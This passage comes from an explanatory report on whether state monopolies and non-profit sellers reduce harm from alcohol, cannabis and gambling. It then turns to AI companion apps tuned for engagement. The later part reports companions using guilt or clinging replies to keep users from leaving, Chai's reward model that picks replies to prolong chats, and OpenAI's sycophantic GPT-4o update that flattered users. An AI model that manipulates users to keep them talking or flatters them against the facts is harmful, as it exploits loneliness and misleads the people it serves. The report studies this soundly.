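Physical machines are harder to correct than websites because someone has to go and fix them in person. The Gambling Commission's *January 2025 Consultation on proposed changes to the GMTS regarding non-compliant machines* led to a new licence condition, in force since 29 July 2026. Once the Commission notifies a venue in writing that a machine breaches the technical standards, the venue must stop offering it to customers.

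## Does harm fall when the seller is a state monopoly or a non-profit?

Companies still earn more when people drink or gamble more, even under advertising rules and stake limits. Some governments have tried to remove that motive by selling the product themselves or leaving it to non-profit groups. People usually drink more after private shops replace state ones, but mainly because there are then more shops, open for longer, selling cheaper alcohol. Public ownership doesn't guarantee restraint either, as American state lotteries promote gambling as heavily as a private company would.

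### Taking the profit out of drink

In 1775, Gustav III of Sweden made distilling a state monopoly, hoping to raise money and reduce drinking. These aims conflicted because the crown earned more when its subjects drank more.

In the 1860s, the city of Gothenburg gave its only licence to sell spirits to a trust whose shareholders could earn no more than 5% a year. The rest of the profit went to the city, which could spend it on libraries, museums and parks. Once the shareholders had earned their 5%, they gained nothing from further sales. The system spread through Sweden and abroad, including to Scotland, where some pubs are still known as "Goths".

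But the town still made money from every extra glass sold, so taxpayers rather than shareholders now benefited from higher sales. Norway tried to avoid this by giving the profits of similar companies to charities instead of using them to cut local taxes.

Americans took up the idea as Prohibition ended. John D. Rockefeller Jr., who had supported Prohibition, paid for a study of what should replace it, and Raymond Fosdick and Albert Scott published the results as *Toward Liquor Control* (1933). Its main proposal was that each state open its own shops and become the only seller of spirits, wine and stronger beer for drinking at home (Levine and Reinarman, *From Prohibition to Regulation*, 1991). Fosdick and Scott expected private sellers to push sales, buy political influence and break the law whenever that increased their profits. Rockefeller wrote in the foreword that to approach the problem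 without removing the profit motive was "only to tinker with it".

Fosdick and Scott also set out a licensing system for states that didn't want to run shops. A model law based on their monopoly plan followed in 1934, and one of its drafters estimated that about 15 states copied it almost word for word.

They were more worried about lawlessness than about drunkenness, which Rockefeller thought other agencies would have to deal with. Even so, Americans' drinking stayed below its 1915 level until the end of the 1960s. This is weak evidence for state shops in particular, because the national figures include the states that chose licensing, and the Depression and the war also affected how much people drank.

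### How Systembolaget sells alcohol

Sweden's state retailer, Systembolaget, dates from 1955. No other shop may sell spirits, wine or beer above 3.5% alcohol, apart from a recent exception for small producers. Systembolaget sells about 70% of the alcohol Swedes drink.

The Swedish state owns all of Systembolaget and instructs it to limit the harm from alcohol. According to the company's *Responsibility Report 2025*, neither its shops nor its head-office departments have sales targets. The company does have financial targets, including a return on equity between 5% and 15%. But Swedish government guidelines have barred bonuses for senior executives of state-owned companies since 2009, so Systembolaget's senior executives can't earn bonuses by selling more alcohol.

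Systembolaget also differs from a private chain in its opening hours, pricing and marketing. *Estimating the public health impact of disbanding a government alcohol monopoly* (Stockwell, Sherk and colleagues, 2018) reports that most Systembolaget shops opened for nine hours on weekdays and five on Saturdays, and closed on Sundays. Private liquor shops in British Columbia opened for about 12 hours a day. Systembolaget charges the same price everywhere, using a fixed markup formula. It doesn't advertise drinks or offer promotional deals, and it tells its staff never to encourage a customer to buy an extra bottle.

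People who plan ahead can still get almost anything, because the company lists about 34,000 products and delivers to customers' homes. Someone who runs out of wine on a Saturday night has to wait until Monday. This comes close to Leitzel's robustness principle, since it barely inconveniences deliberate buyers while making impulsive buying difficult.

In 2025, Systembolaget's return on equity fell from 17.7% to 1.4%, partly because customers bought less alcohol and chose weaker drinks. A private chain would probably have tried to reverse the trend. Systembolaget's chief executive instead said the company had been too slow to cut costs.

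Swedes' total drinking fell from 10.5 litres of pure alcohol per person in 2004 to 8.4 litres in 2024. The state monopoly was in place throughout, so something else must explain most of the fall. Studies of places that changed their system give better evidence of a monopoly's effect.

### What happens after privatisation

The main evidence is still a 2012 review, *Effects of Alcohol Retail Privatization on Excessive Alcohol Consumption and Related Harms* (Hahn, Middleton and colleagues). It found 17 studies of 12 occasions when a government let private shops sell a drink that only state shops had sold before. These changes took place between 1950 and 2000, mostly in American states and the rest in Canada and Finland. Sales of the privatised drink rose by a median of 44.4%. A more recent review of reviews, *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol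 use*, found only 16 separate studies on the question, 15 of which the 2012 review had already covered.

The estimates ranged from no change to a 305% increase, and the middle half fell between 4.5% and 122.5%.

The 44.4% increase refers only to sales of the privatised drink, not to total drinking. If wine supplies a fifth of a state's alcohol, a 44.4% rise in wine sales would add about 9% to total drinking. Sales of the drinks that stayed in state shops fell by a median of 2.2%, which would take off nearly 2%. Total drinking would then rise by about 7%, which is still substantial.

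Researchers sometimes disagreed even about the same event. Iowa let private shops sell wine in 1985. One team found that wine sales rose by 93% over the next 44 months. Another found that they spiked for three years and then settled only 0.5% above where they would otherwise have been, a difference that chance could easily explain. The teams studied different periods, used different statistical models, and disagreed about whether to count wine coolers, sweet mixtures of wine and fruit juice that were becoming popular.

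The only study that followed individual drinkers comes from Finland. In 1969 the country allowed grocery shops to sell medium-strength beer, and the people in the study then drank an average of 1.7 litres more pure alcohol a year. The largest increase was among people who had previously drunk between half a litre and two litres of pure alcohol a year, or at most three small bottles of beer a week. Allowing grocery sales therefore affected light drinkers as well as the heavy drinkers who bring in most of the revenue.

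Researchers have much less evidence on harm than on sales. Hahn and colleagues found one study from Alberta, where traffic deaths fell by 11% as the province gradually privatised, though the fall was not statistically significant. In Iowa, night-time crashes fell by 1.6% and deaths from cirrhosis by 5.5%, but the researchers had no comparison state, and both rates might have been falling anyway. The case that privatisation causes harm relies mostly on the well-established link between how much a population drinks and how many people alcohol injures or kills.

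Most later studies also found that drinking increases when a government weakens or ends its alcohol monopoly. *The IARC Perspective on the Effects of Alcohol Policies*, a summary of work by the World Health Organization's cancer agency, covers 13 studies of such changes. In Washington State, which privatised spirits in 2012, households bought 26% more alcohol a month to drink at home. In Poland, consumption rose by 9% after the monopoly ended in 1990, though the recent end of communism may also have contributed.

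### Is it the owner or the number of shops?

Privatisation usually changes several things at once. When Washington State gave up its monopoly on spirits, the number of places selling them rose from about 330 to more than 1,400. Comparing sales before and after can't show how much of the increase in sales came from the new owners and how much from the extra shops.

Stockwell and colleagues tried to separate these effects for Sweden. They modelled what would happen if private liquor shops replaced Systembolaget, and what would happen if every grocery shop could sell alcohol. They estimated how each change would affect factors such as opening hours and prices, then used earlier research to predict how much drinking would rise or fall.

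| What changes | Private liquor shops | Grocery shops |
|---|---|---|
| More outlets (3 times as many, or 16 times) | +9.5% | +16.4% |
| Sunday opening | +1.0% | +1.2% |
| Longer hours from Monday to Saturday | +3.8% | +4.8% |
| Higher average prices | −2.8% | −1.4% |
| Lower prices for the cheapest drinks | +13.3% | +16.7% |
| More promotion | +2.5% | +5.0% |
| Total drinking | +20.0% | +31.2% |

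The totals are smaller than the sums of the rows because they also count unrecorded alcohol, including purchases abroad, and people would get less of this alcohol if shops at home were more convenient.

In both cases, extra shops and longer hours account for just over half of the predicted effect before that adjustment. Most of the rest comes from lower prices for the cheapest drinks. Promotion has a fairly small effect, though this is the least certain part of the model. The researchers couldn't measure how much more private shops would advertise, so they took an estimate of an advertising ban's effect and reversed it.

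On these figures, a government could get most of the benefit of a monopoly by licensing a few private shops, closing them on Sundays and setting a minimum price. Staff in state shops tend to be stricter about checking ages and refusing drunk customers, an advantage the model leaves out.

Stockwell and colleagues accept this in theory but doubt that it would work in practice, because a private industry has money and a reason to lobby. Scotland passed a minimum price for alcohol in 2012, but the industry's legal challenges delayed it for six years. A monopoly can change its prices quickly. This is a good argument for public ownership, but it concerns politics more than how a shop treats its customers.

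The model also predicts 763 more deaths a year with private liquor shops and 1,234 more with grocery sales. These estimates are much less certain than they look. The researchers added the separate effects together, although some studies have found that policies introduced at the same time have a smaller combined effect than the sum. They also had no Swedish figures for how people respond to the lowest prices, so they used figures from Saskatchewan.

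Much the same team later modelled Finland, where grocery shops already sold beer and other drinks of up to 5.5% alcohol. Sherk, Stockwell and colleagues (2023), in *The public-private decision for alcohol retail systems*, estimated that full privatisation would raise drinking by 9.0%, while a monopoly as broad as Sweden's would reduce it by 15.8%. The reduction would be nearly 23% if Finns didn't respond by bringing more alcohol home from abroad. Again, the number of shops mattered most, followed by the price of the cheapest drinks.

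Sweden actually made a similar change in 1977, when it took medium-strength beer out of grocery shops and returned it to Systembolaget, reducing the number of outlets from 11,550 to 300. Over the next four years, hospital admissions for alcoholism and related conditions fell by 20% among people aged 10 to 19. Road injuries also fell, but assaults rose in three of the four age groups, and many of the changes were not statistically significant. The number of outlets fell by 97%, so the results might have been much the same whoever owned the remaining 300.

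### Quebec's cannabis shops

When Canada legalised cannabis in 2018, each province decided who would sell it. Quebec created a state monopoly, the Société québécoise du cannabis (SQDC), while Alberta and later Ontario licensed many private shops. Sellers in all three provinces had to follow the same federal promotion rules, which makes the provinces easier to compare.

Quebec also set stricter rules than its neighbours. According to the magazine Policy Options (2023), buyers must be at least 21, edibles can't be sweets, desserts or chocolate, and most of the SQDC's profit must go to a fund for prevention and research. But the SQDC is still convenient to buy from, because by 2023 it had nearly 100 shops and offered same-day delivery, with delivery within 90 minutes in a growing number of regions.

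Surveys between 2018 and 2023 found that a smaller share of people used cannabis in Quebec than in the rest of Canada, and that use had grown less since legalisation. Cannabis users in Quebec were also much less likely to use edibles, vapes or concentrates. But Quebec already had relatively low cannabis use before 2018, and its age limit and product rules could have produced these differences even with private shops.

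Hospital records are less favourable to Quebec. *Changes in Cannabis-Attributable Hospitalizations Following Nonmedical Cannabis Legalization in Canada* (Myran, Gaudreault and colleagues, 2023) compared hospital stays due to cannabis in the four largest provinces. The table gives the annual rates per 100,000 people.

| Province | January 2015 to September 2018 | March 2020 to March 2021 | Change |
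|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | 93 | 128 | +37% |
| Ontario | 20 | 24 | +20% |
| Alberta | 74 | 87 | +18% |
| British Columbia | 105 | 94 | −10% |

Quebec had the fewest shops per person and the largest increase in cannabis-related hospital stays. Much of this increase continued an earlier trend, since Quebec's rate was already rising ten times as fast as Ontario's before legalisation. When the number of shops and products grew rapidly elsewhere in 2020, hospital stays per person jumped in the other three provinces, while Quebec's rise was not statistically significant. But Quebec had the biggest jump when these stays were measured as a share of all hospital admissions. Neither measure is reliable for that year, because the pandemic changed how many people went to hospital for other reasons. The fivefold gap between Quebec and Ontario also suggests that hospitals record these cases differently.

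In the four years from spring 2019, the number of licensed cannabis shops in Canada grew 13-fold and prices fell by 28%, but the share of men and of young adults who used cannabis did not change significantly (*Relationships between prices, stores, and usage after recreational cannabis legalization in Canada*, 2025). If a change that large had little effect on cannabis use in these groups, Quebec may have gained less than expected by keeping its shops scarce.

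The SQDC's sales rose 9% to C$809.5 million in the year to March 2026, and its net income rose 12% to C$132.4 million (SQDC, 2026). In the last quarter of 2025, its transactions rose from 6.0 million to 6.4 million, while its average price barely changed, at C$5.64 a gram including taxes (SQDC, 2026). This suggests that revenue grew because the SQDC sold more cannabis, not because it raised prices.

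Global News reported that a 2025 survey showed cannabis use falling in Quebec, with 70% of users buying mainly from the SQDC. If sales grow while use falls, people may be switching from illegal dealers, which the province wants, or fewer users may each be buying more, which would be a bad sign. The sales figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Pharmacies, clubs and trials

Uruguay legalised cannabis in 2013 and lets registered residents choose one of three sources. They can grow up to six plants, join a non-profit club with 15 to 45 members, or buy up to 40 grams a month from a pharmacy. The pharmacies are private businesses, but a state agency licenses the growers, sets the price and limits the strength, and nobody may advertise.

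This left the pharmacies with little reason to promote cannabis or even stock it. Sales began only in July 2017, at 16 pharmacies for the whole country. Some soon withdrew when banks threatened to close their accounts because of American law. Many users kept buying from illegal dealers, partly because the first legal varieties were weak. Hannah Laqueur and colleagues (2020) found no sign that legalisation had increased cannabis use among secondary school students, but pharmacy sales were too new and limited to show much about what a larger system would do.

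Malta and Germany rely on clubs to supply cannabis. Malta legalised them in 2021 and Germany in 2024. In both countries, a club must be non-profit, may have up to 500 members and can't advertise. A German member can get up to 50 grams a month, or 30 grams of weaker cannabis if under 21. Because a club supplies only its members and can't keep a profit, it gains little from persuading them to smoke more.

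Germany's non-profit cannabis clubs supplied less than 0.1% of demand in 2024, according to the first report of the official evaluation, from September 2025. They had been legal for only half of that year, and many were still waiting for a licence or their first harvest. Germany had also made medical cannabis easier to prescribe, and imports more than doubled in 2024 as private companies offered prescriptions online. Someone who can fill in a form and get cannabis by post has little reason to join a club. Non-profit sellers can do little about commercial promotion if a for-profit alternative is more convenient.

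Swiss researchers have run better-controlled tests. In Basel, they randomly gave half of about 370 cannabis users immediate access to legal cannabis from pharmacies, while the others went on buying illegally for six months. The group with legal access scored slightly better on a questionnaire about problematic use, but the difference just missed statistical significance. The improvement was clearer among people who also used other drugs. In a separate, ongoing trial in Lausanne, a non-profit shop sells the cannabis.

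These trials admit only adults who already use cannabis, so they can't show whether legal shops attract new users. The Basel trial also compared legal supply with illegal supply, and no trial has yet randomly assigned users to either non-profit or commercial sellers.

### When the state promotes gambling

A government that owns the seller and needs the money can end up promoting the product, as American state lotteries show. New Hampshire started the first modern American lottery in 1964, and 45 states now have one. Federal law had long kept lottery advertising off radio and television, but in 1975 Congress made an exception for state lotteries, which now spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on advertising.

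Lotteries also typically keep a third or more of what people spend on tickets, compared with 2.7% on a European roulette wheel. A private company with competitors would struggle to charge so much. States use their monopoly to keep the price of gambling high, which might discourage some people, and then advertise to make up for it.

In *Selling Hope* (1989), the economists Charles Clotfelter and Philip Cook argued that lottery agencies behave like businesses trying to maximise revenue. This can happen without any official being greedy, because legislatures include the expected lottery income in their budgets, often for schools. A fall in ticket sales then means higher taxes or spending cuts, and the agency's director has to explain the shortfall. This is why Kleiman wanted health departments to run cannabis shops.

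European gambling monopolies have had similar problems. In 2019 Finland's state company, Veikkaus, had more than 18,000 slot machines, many of them in supermarkets, petrol stations and kiosks, where people came across them while shopping. Its profits of about €1 billion a year paid for sport, the arts, science and social organisations, including health charities, which therefore depended on income from gambling machines. After heavy criticism, Veikkaus removed thousands of machines and introduced the compulsory identification and limits described above. Since 2024 the recipients have got their money from the general state budget instead, so they have less reason to want high gambling revenue, although the treasury has as much reason as before.

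By then, only about half of the money Finns spent on online gambling went to Veikkaus, with most of the rest going to foreign sites. In December 2025, parliament voted to end the monopoly on online betting and casino games. Private companies have been able to apply for licences since March 2026 and can start operating in July 2027. Veikkaus will keep its monopoly on lotteries, scratch cards and physical slot machines. The government hopes licensed companies will bring gamblers back under Finnish rules. But those companies can advertise within limits, so total gambling could grow even as the legal share rises.

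Public ownership can work for gambling. Norway's state gambling company has kept its monopoly and imposed loss limits on its customers. But public ownership has been easier to maintain for alcohol, because sellers have to physically get alcohol to the buyer. A state wine shop with short hours has few legal competitors nearby, while a state casino website competes with casino websites worldwide. This competition gives the website's managers a respectable reason to advertise, since they need to keep customers away from worse operators.

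### Rules that restrain a public seller

Public sellers that show restraint give managers instructions for what to do when health and revenue conflict. Systembolaget's instructions forbid active selling, and the company must consider public health in every business decision. Its owner tracks total drinking in Sweden as well as the company's financial results. An instruction to sell "responsibly" would restrain managers much less if they still had to meet a sales target.

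How much profit the seller makes also matters. In 2024, Systembolaget made a profit of about 331 million kronor, less than 1% of its 39 billion in revenue. The SQDC's net income in 2025–26 was about 16% of its sales. The Swedish state earns far more from alcohol duty than from Systembolaget's profit, so it doesn't need the company to be very profitable. But it still collects more duty when people drink more, as any government that taxes a legal product does, whoever owns the shops.

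Reserving the profit for a good cause solves only part of the problem. Quebec's prevention fund is a better use of cannabis profits than general spending, since higher sales at least pay for more prevention. But recipients can come to depend on the money whatever they do with it, as happened in Finland. A fixed prevention budget, unrelated to sales, would avoid this.

Someone outside the company also needs the power to object. In *Preventing Mission Drift and Commercialization of Government Cannabis Monopolies*, Rychert, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) interviewed people involved with Quebec's cannabis system. Those with a health background overwhelmingly preferred the governance of the cannabis monopoly, the SQDC, to that of the province's older, more profit-oriented alcohol monopoly. But the committee that oversees the SQDC has few formal powers, and many of the company's staff have links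 to the alcohol monopoly. Rychert and colleagues recommend a stronger committee, a clearer separation between the two companies and formal reporting to the health ministry.

Sweden has moved the other way on that last point. Systembolaget answered to the health ministry in 2018 and now answers to the finance ministry. It is too early to say whether this has changed how it behaves. Since June 2025, small breweries, distilleries and vineyards have also been able to sell limited amounts directly to visitors who take part in a tour or talk. Stockwell and colleagues had warned that minor exceptions of this kind could erode the monopoly.

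A public seller gives little protection if the government itself wants more sales, as Ontario shows. The province still owns a large chain of liquor shops, but in 2024 it began letting convenience stores and many more supermarkets sell beer, wine and ready-mixed cocktails. *Closing the Gap Between Evidence and Action* (Giesbrecht and Farkouh, 2026) reports that the province had 2,935 outlets before the change and had licensed 4,700 convenience stores by October 2024. Ontario's chief medical officer had recommended a halt to privatisation, but the premier publicly rejected the advice. The government announced no plan to evaluate the effects.

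Ontario's premier had promised voters more choice and convenience in buying alcohol. Revenue can't explain the decision to expand sales, because the province's budget watchdog expects the expansion to cost the province a net C$1.4 billion between 2024 and 2030. A publicly owned seller answers to politicians, who may want to make alcohol easier to buy even when the treasury loses money.

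## How are AI companions tuned for profit, and what does this do to users?

AI companion companies can measure which replies keep people chatting and then serve more replies like them. Experiments on thousands of users show that this works. People who use companions heavily also tend to be lonelier and see other people less, but the differences are small and it isn't clear whether the heavy use or the isolation comes first. Nobody has yet shown that the tuning itself leaves users worse off. The closest test lasted four weeks and found that a friendlier chatbot made people more attached to it without measurably changing their wellbeing.

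### What the companies sell

Companion apps usually earn money from some combination of subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six popular apps. Five sold premium extras, and three of those five also carried adverts.

Each way of charging makes a slightly different kind of use profitable. An app that shows adverts earns more when people open it more often. HiWaifu, for example, plays a full-screen video advert every time the user opens a chat. A subscriber who pays $10 a month brings in the same amount whether she sends ten messages or ten thousand, but the company pays for the computing power each message uses. In theory, the most profitable subscriber keeps renewing but rarely uses the app.

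People who rarely open an app tend to drop it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that those who chatted more intensively at the start were considerably more likely to still be using it at the end. A company funded by subscriptions therefore also has good reason to encourage frequent use, as long as the computing costs don't exceed the revenue from renewals.

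In-app purchases let the company sell things to users within their relationship with the companion. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) audited Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They opened new accounts in November 2025 and followed a script that included buying and then cancelling a subscription. They recorded dark patterns, which they define as interfaces that shape users' choices or manipulate the information they get, in ways that benefit the designer at the expense of the user's welfare.

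All five apps had their own currency, which makes it harder to see what anything costs and leaves users with leftover amounts they can spend only in the app. Linky users could also spend the currency on random draws of cards of varying rarity, which the researchers classed as gambling. When a Paradot user learned that her companion was forming memories of her and tapped to see them, the app offered her an upgrade instead.

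Rauh and colleagues counted 276 dark patterns across the five apps. The count is a poor measure of how much the designs matter, because a tiny "X" beside a large "subscribe" button counts the same as a hidden charge. The annotators also disagreed about 23 of the patterns, often over whether a design was ordinary marketing or manipulation.

Companion companies don't publish account records like the ones Forrest and McHale analysed for bookmakers, so outsiders can't say how much of the revenue comes from heavy users. The argument that revenue depends on them is well supported for gambling but still a guess for companions. Total revenue from companion apps is small so far. TechCrunch, in a report that Rauh and colleagues cite, put the apps on track to earn $120 million in 2025, not counting general assistants such as ChatGPT.

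### Notifications, rewards and memory

Some of the tuning happens outside the conversation. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency the first time they opened the app each day, and Linky and Paradot also gave them currency for switching on notifications. Linky then sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. To turn them off, users had to find at least four settings on two screens.

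The same three apps gave the relationship a level, as a game would, and higher levels could unlock more "intimacy". Even the apps without daily rewards prompted people to return regularly, sometimes with a message saying the character was worried about where they had been. Mobile games and gambling machines use similar methods. But the audit covered only what a new user sees and didn't measure whether these features changed how much people used the apps.

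Companies can also adjust a companion's memory, which several of the apps advertised in misleading terms, such as "infinite". Memory may matter less than the marketing suggests. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial in which a random half of the chatbots could draw on earlier conversations. People easily noticed the difference, but found the chatbots with memory no more engaging or likeable than those without it. They did rate the chatbots with memory as slightly more like a friend than a tool, by 3 points on a 100-point scale. The trial lasted only four weeks, and a companion that remembers two years of someone's life might be much harder to give up.

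### Training a chatbot to keep people talking

Chai Research, which runs a popular companion app, published an unusually detailed account of engagement training in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The chatbot was tiny by today's standards, but the method is easy to follow and would work just as well on a larger one. Chai started with a version of GPT-J, a free language model, that had been trained further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made the chatbot dull.

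Chai then needed a reward signal, a score for how good each reply is. Other developers paid people to rank replies by hand, but Chai used its own users' behavior. It gave a reply a 1 if the user kept chatting and a 0 if the user left straight afterwards. In another version, a reply got a 0 if the user pressed the button for a different one.

Next they trained a second, smaller model on millions of these labelled replies until it could estimate

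*R*(reply) = the probability that the user carries on, given the conversation so far.

When a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted four replies, the second model scored them, and the app showed the user only the highest-scoring one. Suppose a user writes that she has had a bad day and is going to bed early. One draft wishes her good night and scores 0.4. Another asks whether her boss was to blame and gets the highest score, 0.8, because people usually answer questions like that. The app shows her the question, which may keep her up even though no programmer told the system to do that.

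Finally, Chai ran A/B tests, giving randomly chosen groups of users different versions of its chatbot and comparing what they did. One 30-day test compared three versions, each using a different reward signal to choose replies, with the same chatbot without a reward model. "Retention" here is the share of new users still using the app on day 30.

| What the second model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention |
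|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in every 100 new users would otherwise have lasted until day 30, a 30.3% increase means that about 13 did. Shorter tests found larger increases in conversation length. The largest gain is 70% in the abstract but 54% in the results section, and part of the 54% came from switching to a different version of the chatbot.

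In the middle row, training the chatbot to avoid replies that users rejected hardly lengthened conversations, yet it increased the number of returning users by twice as much as training directly for longer conversations. People returned because a chatbot that talks less nonsense is a better product. This is the best evidence for the companies' argument that engagement training can improve a companion as well as make it clingy.

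But Chai couldn't tell these apart from its measurements. The company recorded how long people chatted, how often they rejected replies and whether they came back, and it assumed that captivated users would chat longer and return more often. It didn't ask whether anyone felt better or worse. A reply that got an answer would earn the same score whether it cheered the user up or played on her loneliness.

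### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Training a model to win approval can go wrong in a similar way, as OpenAI found with its general assistant, ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then ran on. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised bad ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive ones. Researchers call this sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them more than the facts warrant. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

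OpenAI explained the following week that it had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them, and the new signal had weakened an older one that limited flattery. Before the release, some of the company's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But it scored well on standard tests, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

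OpenAI wasn't trying to lengthen conversations when it made this change, and it quickly reversed it once people complained. But the episode shows that a feature can pass an A/B test because users like each reply, even if they would object to the pattern once they saw it. If the flattery had been less obvious, OpenAI might have kept the change.

### When the user says goodbye

People often say goodbye to a companion before they close the app, which gives the company a chance to persuade them to stay. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in three sets of chat records. More than half of the longest conversations included one, so the most absorbed users are also the most likely to say goodbye.

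To see how the apps respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each of six apps and classified the replies. PolyBuzz used emotional manipulation to try to keep the user in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average for these five was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did this.

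The comparison includes only one wellness app, so it is weak evidence that the profit motive explains the difference. Chai, which had openly trained its chatbot for engagement, had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. Some of the clinginess may also come from the characters. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a character written as jealous will presumably object when a user leaves, whatever the company's business model. The company still decides whether to allow such replies, and it has little reason to remove them if they keep users talking.

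Manipulative replies to a goodbye do keep users chatting, at least for a minute or so. In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. They received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies copied from the apps, and could then leave or continue. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

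| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

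The abstract reports up to 14 times more engagement, a multiple that is so large because people who got the neutral reply did almost nothing afterwards. The strongest tactic kept people for an extra 82 seconds. The participants were also new to the chatbot, received a small payment, and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year might stay much longer, or might have learned to ignore such tactics.

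It is hard to describe the extra chatting as the company giving customers more of what they want. Curiosity and anger explained it, while ratings of enjoyment did not. Among 250 people who kept typing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. About four in ten replied politely, and some of them offered to come back later.

The last column gives a reason to doubt that competition will solve the problem. Users punish an app that grabs them by the arm, but they don't seem to mind the hint that there is one more thing to say, which held them longest. A company that tested both tactics and cared about its reputation would drop the arm-grabbing and keep the hint.

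Together with Chai's results, these experiments leave little doubt that tuning can make people use a companion more. Researchers assigned the versions at random and measured what people actually did. They know less about the size of the effect on today's apps because the companies keep their tests private.

### Less lonely, at least for a while

More time with a companion seems to do some people good, and if that were true of users generally, none of this would be a public concern. In the loneliness study that supplied some of De Freitas and colleagues' chat records, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the psychology of these relationships, this line of research found that companions relieve loneliness temporarily, mainly because people feel heard. They relieved it more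 than watching YouTube or journaling did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

Matching a stranger is a weak test, though lonely people may not have anyone better to talk to at midnight. In another study covered by the review, people who texted a companion every day became less lonely, but they improved less than people who texted a randomly chosen student of their own age. The comparison slightly favoured the human partners, because each pair had met briefly beforehand. The review also describes a six-week study in which students who received a wellness companion reported better wellbeing than students who didn't.

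Companions may occasionally stop suicidal thoughts. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika and reported in 2024 that 3% credited it with doing so. The study relied on users' own accounts and had no comparison group, but a law that made companions useless to such people would do serious harm.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and longer trial by OpenAI and MIT. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each person used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything at all, which made nine groups.

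Loneliness fell very slightly over the month (a coefficient of −0.02 on a scale from 1 to 4), and so did the time people spent socialising (−0.02 on a scale from 0 to 5). But every group used ChatGPT, so the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, caused either change.

The differences between the groups were also small. People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything (by 0.03 on the same scale), but they depended on the chatbot slightly less.

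### Heavy users

At the end of the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who had spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after allowing for how lonely, sociable or dependent they were at the start. The associations were modest, with coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness and 0.10 for dependence, which the researchers measured on a scale from 1 to 5.

The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot at random, but each person decided how long to use it. Someone whose marriage broke down in the second week would probably become lonelier and chat more, whichever chatbot they had. So the trial's evidence on heavy use is no better than a good survey's.

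Newer research follows people for longer but has the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users between 2024 and 2026 and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How much people used the app at the start didn't directly predict their wellbeing at the follow-up. But people who used it intensively at the start tended to still be using it intensively a year later, and intensive users at that point had lower wellbeing and spent less time with other people in person.

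People whose use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each additional standard deviation of time with others was associated with wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two puts this last effect at about 0.02 standard deviations of wellbeing, which is very small for an average user, though the average could include a few people who have stopped going out altogether.

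Zhang and colleagues suggest that companions displace human company. But people with fewer friends to see also have more time to chat, and the data fit both explanations equally well because the follow-up survey measured chatting, socialising and wellbeing at the same time. Almost two thirds of the original group also didn't answer the follow-up, and those whose lives had changed most may have been the hardest to reach.

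Why people use a chatbot may be a better warning sign than how much time they spend on it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up with 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment in which some of them had used chatbots daily for emotional and social conversations. The experiment had increased their attachment to the chatbot, with no detected increase in dependence. The follow-up measured problematic use, meaning use that people struggle to control and that interferes with the rest of their lives. Using AI to manage feelings predicted problematic use better than frequent use did.

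This is plausible, since a programmer may use a chatbot all day without any trouble. But the questionnaire used to measure problematic use includes a question about whether people turn to the chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness. People who use AI for emotional support will therefore score higher almost by definition, which accounts for part of the result.

Users' own accounts are mixed. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used software to extract 11,245 benefits and 10,852 harms from 248,830 posts in Reddit forums about companions. Users who treated the chatbot as a coach were particularly likely to describe damage to their offline relationships or goals, and romance wasn't always the most disruptive kind of relationship. People who post about their companions aren't typical users, but the result suggests that rules for "AI girlfriends" alone might miss some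 users who get into difficulty.

The link between heavy use and poorer wellbeing is therefore fairly consistent but weak. It would justify watching heavy users closely, but a government can't use it to estimate how much better off those users would be if they used the product less.

### Does the tuning do the harm?

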